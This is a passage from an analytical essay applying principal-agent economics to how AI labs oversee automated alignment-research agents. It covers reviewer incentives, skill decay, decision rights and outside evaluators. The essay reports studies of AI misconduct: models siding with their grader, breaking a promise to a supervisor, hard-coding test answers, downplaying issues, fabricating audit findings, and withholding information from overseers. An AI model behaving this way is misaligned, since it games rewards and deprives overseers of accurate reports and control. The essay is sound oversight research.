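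In this example, giving humans decision rights is better than giving them to the AI only when β is below 0.8. People with decision rights stay alert if they would dislike the AI's choice enough to look for something better. An overseer who is happy with whatever the AI suggests may keep the final say and still do little work. In both cases the lab would do better without an AI. If the human decides, an AI is worth having only when q is at least as high as α.

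Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may even want an AI whose choices its staff dislike, because this keeps the staff attentive. Deliberately making a research agent worse seems a poor way to keep alignment researchers attentive. Their model assumes that the AI picks the company's preferred option whenever it knows which one that is. If a research agent's aims differ from the lab's, people may become just as inattentive, and their inattention will do more harm.

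### Paying people to find rare errors

An overseer often reviews finished work instead of searching for options herself. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, argue that the pay needed to keep such reviewers careful rises sharply as AI improves, because they must spend effort on work that is almost always correct (summarised in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). A company may then hold back the AI, use it without supervision or choose a less reliable one.

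Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. Suppose a reviewer who makes effort x catches an AI error with probability x, at a personal cost of x²/2, and the lab wants x = 0.8. If the lab pays R for each correct final result, the reviewer's effort increases their pay only when the AI was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − q. The reviewer therefore chooses x = (1 − q)R, so R must be 0.8/(1 − q). R is 8 at an error rate of 10% and 800 at 0.1%, although the effort costs the reviewer 0.32 in both cases.

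Yin and colleagues show that with more complicated rewards for accuracy, the required pay may grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit as errors become rarer. The result assumes that pay can't fall below zero, so the lab can't fine a reviewer for a missed error.

Their solution is to plant errors. Suppose the lab puts a deliberate error into 5% of results and pays a bonus of 16 for each one the reviewer finds. The reviewer's effort is then 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, however good the AI is. The average pay is 0.64 per result.

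We can infer from the model that, in this example, a bonus for each real error found would cost the same on average. But the lab would have to confirm that each reported error is real, and the rewards would be very irregular.

| AI error rate | Average pay per result if the lab rewards accuracy | Bonus per genuine error | Bonus per planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1% | 80 | 80 | 16 |
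| 0.1% | 800 | 800 | 16 |

At an error rate of 0.1%, a careful reviewer would find one genuine error in every 1,250 results. Few people would stay alert for such a rare reward, however large. With planted errors, the same reviewer finds about one error in every 25 results and so gets regular feedback. A lab could pay reviewers for finding genuine errors as well as planted ones, since it cares about the genuine ones.

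Reviewers must not be able to spot the planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these errors by altering the AI's output or reusing its past mistakes. They tested their scheme on simulated workers who respond to incentives exactly as the theory assumes, so it still needs a test on people.

Planting errors for reviewers to find is harder in alignment research. A lab can easily plant a bug or a leaked answer, but it can't plant a subtle conceptual mistake that nobody there knows how to recognise. Reviewers might become very good at finding bugs without getting better at asking whether an experiment measures honesty. Past mistakes are more realistic, but the lab can reuse only those that someone eventually found. It also has to track every planted error so that none ends up in a safety assessment.

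It would also help to know where the AI is likely to fail. Bastani and Cachon find that companies benefit from an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose an AI makes errors in 2% of its results. If the errors could be anywhere, the accuracy reward in the example has to be 40 on every result. If they all fall within a known fifth of the results, the error rate there is 10%, and the lab has to pay 8 on those results and nothing on the rest. An alignment lab might therefore benefit more from knowing an agent's weak points than from a small improvement in its average accuracy.

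A reviewer can also hand the review to an AI. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) argue in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that AI makes satisfactory work especially easy to produce, so employers have to pay more to get excellent work. Reviewing seems vulnerable to this, because a fluent report may look much the same whether or not the reviewer checked anything. Naito cites an estimate that AI alone wrote 21% of the reviews submitted for a major 2026 machine learning conference. Planted errors would expose such reviews only if the AI missed the errors.

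### When people rely on AI too much

People may check too little for sensible reasons of their own. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task alone, use an AI, or use an AI and check the result. The worker has no biases and knows how good the AI is, but cares less about failure than the employer does.

Under the paper's default numbers, a worker who scores 0.5 on both of its ability scales checks the AI's work and catches about 40% of its errors when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The worker checks less as the AI improves, and stops completely once the AI succeeds 87.5% of the time, though the remaining errors may matter a great deal to the employer. Huang and colleagues also find that a tiny difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one way of working to another. Two reviewers with almost the same skills may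 behave very differently, so a lab can't assume that its average reviewer is typical.

When a worker has too little stake in failure, the natural remedy is to raise that stake, by rewarding the worker for finding errors or holding the worker responsible for missing them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that studies of reliance on AI often overlook rewards and accountability, although both shape behaviour in real organisations, and calls the role of incentives in human-AI work largely unexplored. There is therefore little evidence on which kind of incentive would work best.

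Research that Huang and colleagues cite found that workers rely more on AI advice when a task is harder and less predictable, even if the AI is less accurate on such tasks. Judging whether a new kind of model is safe is both hard and unpredictable, so an overseer may be especially inclined to accept an agent's view on it, even if that view is less reliable than usual. Workers also tend to check AI advice less carefully under time pressure.

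People can also misjudge how good an AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who set their effort based on wrong beliefs about an AI's ability. Whether a better AI improves joint results depends partly on those beliefs. An overseer who knew an agent's measured error rate on each kind of task could avoid some of these misjudgments. She might still check too little, since the workers in Huang and colleagues' model check too little even when their beliefs are perfectly accurate.

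The experiments described earlier found similar lapses among some managers and AI judges, but none tested alignment researchers deciding whether to trust a safety result.

### Keeping the ability to check

A reviewer who stays alert can still lose the skill to recognise errors. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After they began using AI assistance, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, and other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the decline.

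Bauer also gives a formula for how much work people must do themselves to keep their skill. Let π be the AI's failure rate, φ the speed at which people learn from failures and γ the speed at which unused skill fades. If people work through a share s of cases themselves, their skill stays constant when φπs = γ(1 − s), which gives

s = γ/(φπ + γ).

Bauer estimates that s is 75% for software development, where the AI's assumed failure rate is 30%, and 92% for radiology, where the assumed rate is 10%. If φ and γ are equal, a failure rate of 1% would require an s of 99%.

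That would leave almost nothing for the AI to do. The formula gives such high figures because it treats AI failures as the only thing people learn from. A researcher who designs her own experiments also learns from her own mistakes, so the true share is probably much lower. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. As an agent's failures become rarer, approving its work teaches people less about how it fails, so they need other practice, such as running some experiments without AI help or studying past failures.

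Practice leaves fewer hours in the week for reviewing. In the earlier example, an overseer with 40 hours did best by reviewing three results, for a total value of 2.41. If she spends eight of those hours practising unaided, the best she can do is 1.96. But if her skill fades without practice until she needs three hours instead of two to halve her chance of missing a fault, she can get only 1.61, even with all 40 hours. Giving up a fifth of her time to practise is worthwhile if her reviews would otherwise become more than 25% slower.

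Practice keeps current reviewers capable but doesn't produce new ones. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a "Missing Junior Loop", in which a company that automates entry-level jobs has fewer experts later to check the AI, because people become experts by doing routine work. In Anthropic's August study, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, which gives labs a reason to automate entry-level research. A lab that wants reviewers in five years may have to let junior researchers run experiments that an agent could run more cheaply, and count the extra expense as spending on oversight.

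## What the AI researcher is trained to want

Checking matters less when the agent wants what the overseer wants. An employer can bring a subordinate's aims closer to the firm's through hiring, pay and the prospect of promotion, and a lab does this with an AI through training. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), an AI attempts tasks many times, a *grader* scores the attempts, and an optimisation step makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another AI. Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome here means only that its choices consistently favour that outcome.

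Aghion and Tirole treat congruence as fixed, but in a footnote they mention ways to raise it: recruiting and training employees carefully, designing their careers, and restricting what they may do. The gain can be large. In the earlier example with e = 0.9 and c_P = 2, raising α from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the overseer's payoff from 0.59 to 0.82. Halving c_P, which measures how hard checking is for her, would lift it only to 0.65.

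Training changes the AI itself, whereas a bonus leaves the employee who takes it the same person as before. The result of training could be a system that pursues the lab's aim or one that pursues whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second kind a *reward-seeker*. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the lab intends, so the overseer may not be able to tell which one she has, even after a thousand good scores.

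### The cost of misplaced trust

Suppose the overseer believes α is 0.9. Her best level of checking is E = (1 − 0.9 × 0.9)/2 = 0.095. If α is really 0.3, the right level is (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)/2 = 0.365, nearly four times as much.

She expects a payoff of 0.82 and gets 0.33, mostly because the agent is worse than she thought. If she had known this and checked accordingly, she would have got 0.40, so misplaced trust accounts for only 0.07 of the shortfall. She would lose the same amount by treating an agent with an α of 0.9 as if its α were 0.3.

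Those losses are small and equal because, in the basic model, a choice that doesn't suit her merely brings her nothing. Suppose instead that such a choice does damage D, and that she refuses proposals she hasn't understood whenever she would lose on average by approving them.

| Damage D, with B = 1 | Loss from trusting too much (α is 0.3, she believes 0.9) | Loss from trusting too little (α is 0.9, she believes 0.3) |
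|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.21 |

With moderate damage, trusting the agent too little is slightly worse than trusting it too much, because she throws away a lot of good research. With heavy damage, trusting it too much loses her more than nine times as much as trusting it too little. A lab that can't tell which kind of agent it has should therefore lean towards distrust on dangerous decisions, but it has no reason to do so on every decision.

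### Better measures and less checking

In one extension of the model, Aghion and Tirole let the principal pay the agent a bonus whenever the chosen project brings her the full profit B. If the bonus is worth at least as much to him as his private benefit, he always recommends her favourite project. If it is slightly smaller, he still recommends his own favourite, though he works harder than he would without a bonus.

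Aghion and Tirole conclude that a higher bonus gives the agent more real authority, for two reasons. The agent investigates more, so he has a proposal more often. The principal investigates less, because the agent is more likely to know the answer and because part of the profit now goes to him. When Du Pont and General Motors reorganised into divisions with their own profits, each manager's performance became easier to measure. They think easier measurement alone probably shifted real authority to the managers.

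Neither reason applies directly to an AI whose effort depends on its computing budget and which takes no share of the profit. But a good measure can still shift authority to an AI by giving the overseer grounds to trust it. If training on a better measure raised α from 0.6 to 0.9, the overseer would cut her checking from 0.23 to 0.095, and the AI's chance of deciding would rise from 0.69 to 0.81. Anthropic's August researchers went further and used the score in place of their own judgement of each method.

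That is sensible if the measure captures what the overseer cares about. The danger is that a good score also makes her more confident about things it doesn't measure. An agent that has reliably reduced sycophancy on public benchmarks may have earned authority over sycophancy experiments, but that record is little evidence of how well it can judge whether a model is scheming.

### When a capable subordinate stays silent

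An overseer can check an agent's work with less effort if the agent tells her where to look. The agent might know, for instance, which three of an experiment's 50 files contain the doubtful steps. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would volunteer such information before he and his superior investigate.

Telling her makes it more likely that she learns the payoffs and picks her own favourite, which is worth βb to the agent on average. If she learns nothing, the agent gets b whenever it is informed, which has probability e. Sharing therefore helps the agent only if

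βb > eb, or β > e.

Suppose α and β are both 0.6, and the agent's information would cut the overseer's cost c_P from 4 to 2. An agent that learns the payoffs half the time gains by sharing this information, since it often needs her help. An agent that learns them 90% of the time loses by sharing. Her checking would double from 0.115 to 0.23, which would raise her payoff from 0.57 to 0.59 but lower the agent's from 0.87 to 0.83. The agent's aims are the same in both cases, so greater competence alone is enough to make withholding the information its better choice.

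An agent with the formal right to decide has no such reason for silence, because the overseer can't overrule it and might help when it is ignorant. Aghion and Tirole therefore find that when aims differ a lot, an independent agent shares more information than a subordinate. Giving an agent that right over a dangerous decision would be unwise, since the overseer would get candid information about something she could no longer stop. A very capable agent might still not bother to share. If e is 0.9, it needs her help one time in ten, so even the small effort of writing things down could outweigh the benefit.

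The disclosure condition applies to an AI only if the AI prefers some outcomes and expects candour to lead to others. Many systems may do neither, but training could still lead them to withhold information. If an agent is rewarded when a reviewer approves its report, and reviewers less often approve reports that mention doubts, training will tend to make the agent leave doubts out. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists "downplaying issues" among the things current AIs routinely do to score well, along with writing the expected test answers into their code.

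### Models that side with their grader

Testing whether a model is a reward-seeker requires separating what the grader rewards from what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3, an older model, saved at four points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training.

The researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts about the grader's preferences, because a capable model might recognise the test if a prompt stated them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader liked single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership liked double ones, and another learned the reverse. If each copy then used the style its own grader supposedly liked, the model was following the grader.

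The grader's influence on the model grew during training, on average across 14 coding tests. The results changed much less when the documents set users against leadership, or either of them against EU law. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders in particular, not just better at absorbing documents.

The researchers then studied honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task.

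| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model expected a reward for honesty (the right-hand condition), the late version broke its promise less often than the early one. An overseer who tested only this condition would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

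Training a model to cheat on coding tests had a similar effect. On one coding test, changing the supposed grader's preference shifted the style of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15.

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. RL may increase reward-seeking in only some models, or the method may miss the increase in some. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents repeatedly before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret.

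Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind Anthropic's August agents, shows hints of related behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the model's internal activity showed signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading. A model must be aware of a grader to side with it, though awareness alone does not show that it does.

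### Why reward-seeking might spread

RL can make a habit more common even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a simple simulation where the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. A trait that did not affect the reward still spread when it tended to accompany good actions, and became rarer when it tended to accompany bad ones. A research agent could pick up a confident tone this way if its better reports happened to be the confident ones.

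*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research and others, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

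Suppose 1% of a model's attempts use a trick that works in only one environment, and another 1% involve working out what the grader rewards, which helps in every environment. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.2 where it works, and the odds of reasoning about the grader by 1.1.

After 100 rounds in one environment, the trick is thousands of times more common than grader-reasoning. If the lab instead spreads the 100 rounds over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick gets only ten rounds and grows from 1% to about 6%. Grader-reasoning gets all 100 rounds and, taken by itself, grows from 1% to over 99%.

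An automated alignment researcher would need varied training, because research is varied. Such training favors aims that work on every task. Reward-seeking is one, but doing the task properly is another, provided that graders reward it, so variety doesn't make reward-seeking inevitable. Reward-seeking gains the advantage where graders make mistakes, which they often do on fuzzy research tasks.

A lab may be able to predict some of this before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast of how far RL would raise each part of a model's reward, based on how much the scores varied between attempts. The forecast used a learning constant fitted to one run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. An overseer could use such a forecast to reject a reward that would amplify a bad habit, but only if she already knew about the habit and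 could measure it.

### How far good training carries over

Labs also train directly for good behaviour, and the evidence on how well that generalises is mixed. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and the reasons for them, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved results on the test but not on separate audits.

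OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage traits such as honesty improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The gains persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

However, Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

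These findings can all be true. Kutasov and colleagues found both good and bad generalisation in one study, depending on the training data, and their results favour explaining principles to a model over training it repeatedly on example cases. But benchmarks and audits are graded, so a model that seeks reward might do well on them too.

Current models may be aligned well enough that this does not matter much yet. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but expresses strong worry about future ones. An overseer who agreed would have some reason to trust today's research agents, but the plan to have each agent align its successor also depends on future agents.

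### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Some of the difficulty would remain even if training worked perfectly, because nobody can write down everything a reward should cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare rewards to employment contracts, which also leave out most of what could happen.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot may knock it over. A human worker would walk round the vase even if their contract didn't mention it, because people fill the gaps in contracts with common sense, social norms and law. They conclude that better reward functions won't be enough, and that AI systems also need to learn how people fill such gaps.

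Anthropic's August agents ran into a similar gap. Their rules allowed some loss in instruction-following, and the agents used up most of it. A colleague asked to make a model less sycophantic would probably have understood that the model should stay as useful as possible.

Aghion and Tirole's model also begins with an incomplete contract. The parties can't describe the projects in advance, so their contract specifies only who will decide. The overseer's formal authority therefore still has a purpose when training improves, because someone has to decide the cases that the reward left out. If she has stopped checking because the agent scores well, the agent decides those cases.

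*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, presents an economic model of a firm whose owner keeps formal authority but can't undo the way an AI has already spent its computing capacity. The AI values the firm's profit, but also a *proxy score*, which it can raise by, for example, passing an evaluation without solving the problem. It diverts capacity to the score until it would value the profit lost from diverting one more unit as much as the score gained.

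The amount of computing an agent diverts can be sensitive to how much it values proper work. In a simplified version, an agent has 100 hours of computing and values b diverted hours at 20 log(1 + b/10). If it values each hour of proper work at 1, it diverts 10 hours. At 0.5 it diverts 30, and at 2 it diverts none. A lab could therefore reduce the diversion by making the reward depend more on real results, if it can observe them.

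Pinter also finds that more verification doesn't always leave people better off. When every firm verifies more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly restores the temptation to divert. This effect works through the labour market and has no obvious counterpart inside one lab. It seems more relevant that moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification can help, though the owner in Pinter's model knows exactly what the AI values, which an alignment overseer doesn't.

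### Rewarding doubts without inviting false ones

If approval is the only reward, an agent that knows of a flaw in its own paper has an incentive not to disclose it. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of sound papers and catch 10% of hidden flaws. A paper with a hidden flaw then has an 81% chance of approval (0.9 × 0.9). If disclosing the flaw cuts that chance to 30%, and approval earns a reward of 1, the agent's expected reward is 0.51 higher when it stays silent.

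The bonus for each confirmed flaw the agent discloses would have to be between 0.51 and 0.60. Below that range, disclosure wouldn't be worthwhile for the agent. Above it, a flawed paper would bring more reward than a sound one, so the agent would gain by putting flaws into its own work. If reviewers caught half of the hidden flaws unaided, any bonus from 0.15 to 0.60 would work. If they caught none, no bonus would work, so rewarding disclosure can supplement human checking but can't replace it.

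This arithmetic is an inference from the economics, but a related problem has already appeared in training. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established.

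Two changes helped: a judge compared pairs of investigations of the same model, and half of the training used models with nothing planted in them. The auditor's quality score rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and its score for avoiding false alarms stayed at 99.6. A lab could similarly train research agents to report doubts, using a mix of sound papers and papers with known flaws. It could also leave approval out of the reward, so that the agent loses no reward when its doubts keep a paper from being approved.

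Rewarding checkable work is useful whatever the agent's aims are. The rewards could cover code that can be rerun, complete logs, and predictions recorded before the result. Suppose such work lowers c_P from 2 to 1. If α is 0.9, the overseer's payoff rises only from 0.82 to 0.83. If α is 0.3 and she knows it, her payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.54. If α is 0.3 but she believes it is 0.9, her payoff still rises from 0.33 to 0.39, because she checks twice as much when checking is easier.

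Both kinds of reward need someone who can confirm a flaw or rerun an experiment. An agent might suspect that ten papers on scheming share a false assumption, but if nobody can establish whether they do, rewarding the suspicion would only teach the agent to produce plausible suspicions. A lab has to hope that the candour it rewarded on work it could check carries over to such questions.

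## Which decision rights labs keep, and how to tell whether they are real

A lab that is unsure of its AI agents' goals will rely on its right to overrule them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people decide when to train a model, when to release it and when to stop. By late 2026, both had brought in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had delayed a training run. These steps could strengthen those decision rights, but a lab can find out who actually makes the decisions only by measuring it.

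### Rights over training, release and stopping

OpenAI has used its right to pause at least once, in July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable. He believes people can build AI safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

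That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. AI agents produce a growing share of the evidence, so the leaders could keep the right to stop and never see a reason to use it.

For alignment research, the start of training and the start of internal use matter at least as much as commercial release, because agent N+1 can influence agent N+2 even if no customer ever uses it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either step.

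Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the proposal. He expects disputes over what counts as an unacceptable risk, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. But he prefers those disputes to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work, as they largely do without such a law.

### What it means that Claude "led" 26% of the work

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and people still supervised the work that counted as led by Claude.

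So the estimate describes who directed the work, not who had real authority over it. If Claude led 26 of 100 pieces of work, and the supervisors understood half of those 26 well enough to choose differently, Claude really decided only the other 13. If people also accepted Claude's analysis unread in 20 of the 74 pieces they led, Claude would have decided 33, but the published figure would be 26% in both cases.

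In February, the raters gave the label to fewer than one piece of work in a hundred. If the same raters applied the same standard in both months, they weren't giving it out freely, and the rise is easier to trust than the level, which depends on where they drew the line between leading and helping. Anthropic could ask the people who did the work to label a sample themselves, but their answers might also be inaccurate. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI systems, objected to the use of a staff survey, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

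Claude's choices have also improved. The Next Web describes an internal test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A supervisor who knows this has less reason to insist on her own choice, so supervision will probably change fewer outcomes as Claude leads a larger share of the work.

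### Delays and waiting periods

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted to improve both. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

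Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay holds back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both may be right, because Anthropic may give up a good part of its lead over a rival while its other research continues, so the postponed run can start from better methods.

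Neither figure measures how the delay affects human control, which depends on whether people use the six weeks to learn something that could change a decision. With more time, people should at least approve less work without reading it. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety.

The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders will bear a real expense to hold back a model, and a right to refuse is worth little without that willingness. But they were applying a general standard, and Amodei's account doesn't mention any agent that reported the model was ready and was overruled. The delay is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an agent's safety report looked good and the overseer couldn't judge it.

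As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates the effect at about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These estimates are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

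As Lotz describes it, the 14-day wait applies to capability research, so a new model could start on alignment research the day its training ends. One advantage is that alignment researchers get to use a better tool first. But a model that nobody knows well yet could then help choose a measure of success, or write part of the assessment that determines what it may do on day 15. A lab could avoid this by not letting a new model work on safety assessments during the wait, and trying it on work that people can check.

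### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given METR's staff access like that of its own employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Both companies let evaluators publish independently, though on different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff; others have less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
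| Scope | Employee-like access | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can do | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

OpenAI's arrangement brings in more points of view, but an assessor with an agreed scope may be unable to pursue a concern that leads outside it. METR works at both companies, so anything METR tends to overlook could go unnoticed at both. These arrangements give assessors rights to look and to publish, but the companies still decide whether to train or release a model.

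A METR study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research shows why the terms matter. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR worked on the study for 11 weeks between August and October. It drew on about 15 interviews and a large amount of internal data, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks.

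Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators report that the company removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and explain whether its findings depended on them.

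METR therefore had evidence it could examine, while the public mostly has to trust METR's conclusions. That is still better than relying on a company's unsupported word. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures for one indicator. Only someone with access to both versions could have noticed the difference in emphasis.

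METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May it found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

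That review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it concerned. Anthropic may have heard METR's view earlier. But if a lab replaces its research agents every few months, a review that takes 16 weeks can mainly influence the next decision. Embedded staff could strengthen human control more if they saw a safety assessment before the company acted on it, even if they published their own view later.

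### Who has to agree before anyone can stop

Outside evaluators, safety teams and executives don't all want the same thing, and Aghion and Tirole consider what happens when principals with different aims share authority over one agent. The conflict can make a veto more likely, and it can also give each principal a reason to investigate for herself, because she can't rely on the others' recommendations. But if the principals decide collectively, the agent may be able to play them off against each other. An AI agent could do this without planning to, if training had taught it to give each reader the summary that reader prefers.

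Much depends on the rule for stopping. Aghion and Tirole point out that requiring all the superiors to agree before intervening makes intervention harder and leaves more decisions to the subordinate. Suppose three reviewers judge a model independently, and each objects to 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones.

| Who must object to stop the model | Unsafe models stopped | Safe models stopped |
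|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 94% | 27% |
| Two of the three | 65% | 3% |
| All three | 22% | 0.1% |

In the earlier case, where nine models in ten are safe and approving an unsafe model does 99 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good, only the first rule is good enough, and by a small margin. It also holds up more than a quarter of the safe models, so a company under commercial pressure would be tempted to require a second objection before holding a model up. More than a third of unsafe models would then get through, even though the change would look like a modest one in procedure.

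The table assumes that the reviewers don't talk to each other. If they do, a reviewer who can demonstrate a flaw will probably persuade the others, and the choice of rule will matter less. On fuzzy questions a reviewer often has only a suspicion, which may not persuade anyone else, so the right to stop a model without the others' agreement matters most there.

### Counting reversals

Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring who has real authority in an organisation by giving people questionnaires, looking at whom decisions favour, seeing whom people court, or counting how often superiors overrule subordinates. A lab could try the last method most easily, but its results are also the easiest to misread.

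Suppose an overseer rejects 4 of an agent's 200 proposals, or 2%. She may have read them all and agreed with nearly all of them, or she may have read very few. The agent may also have held back proposals it expected her to reject. Aghion and Tirole warn that a count of reversals has to allow for this self-censorship. If the agent drafted 250 proposals and dropped 50 because she would have rejected them, then 54 of the 250, or 22%, were ruled out because of her preferences.

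A firm can rarely find out what its managers decided not to propose. A lab has a better chance, because its agents' abandoned drafts and written plans may still be in the logs. The lab could show the overseer a sample of the dropped proposals. If she would have refused most of them, she has more authority than one would infer from the 2%. If she would have wanted many of them, the agent has been narrowing her choices.

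Even an overseer with complete authority may rarely overrule an agent, because she wants to keep the reputation Aghion and Tirole describe for stepping in only on important matters. Her approval record then looks like rubber-stamping. A lab can distinguish restraint from rubber-stamping by asking overseers to write down, before they approve a proposal, what they would have done themselves. If an overseer approved 196 proposals and recorded a definite, well-informed reservation about 30 of them, she chose to let those 30 pass. She couldn't have written the reservations without reading the proposals, unless she had an AI write them for her.

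A lab should not set a target for how often overseers reverse agents' decisions. An overseer with a quota would probably meet it by overruling agents on choices that hardly matter, and would lose her reputation for restraint.

### Asking the same question twice

A lab can also repeat a decision and change only what the agent recommends. (This test and the remaining ones extend Aghion and Tirole's idea, but they don't propose them.) Suppose overseers choose between two experiments in each of 50 cases. When they see the agent's recommendation, they pick its preferred experiment 45 times. A similar group that sees the same files without a recommendation picks the agent's preferred experiment 30 times.

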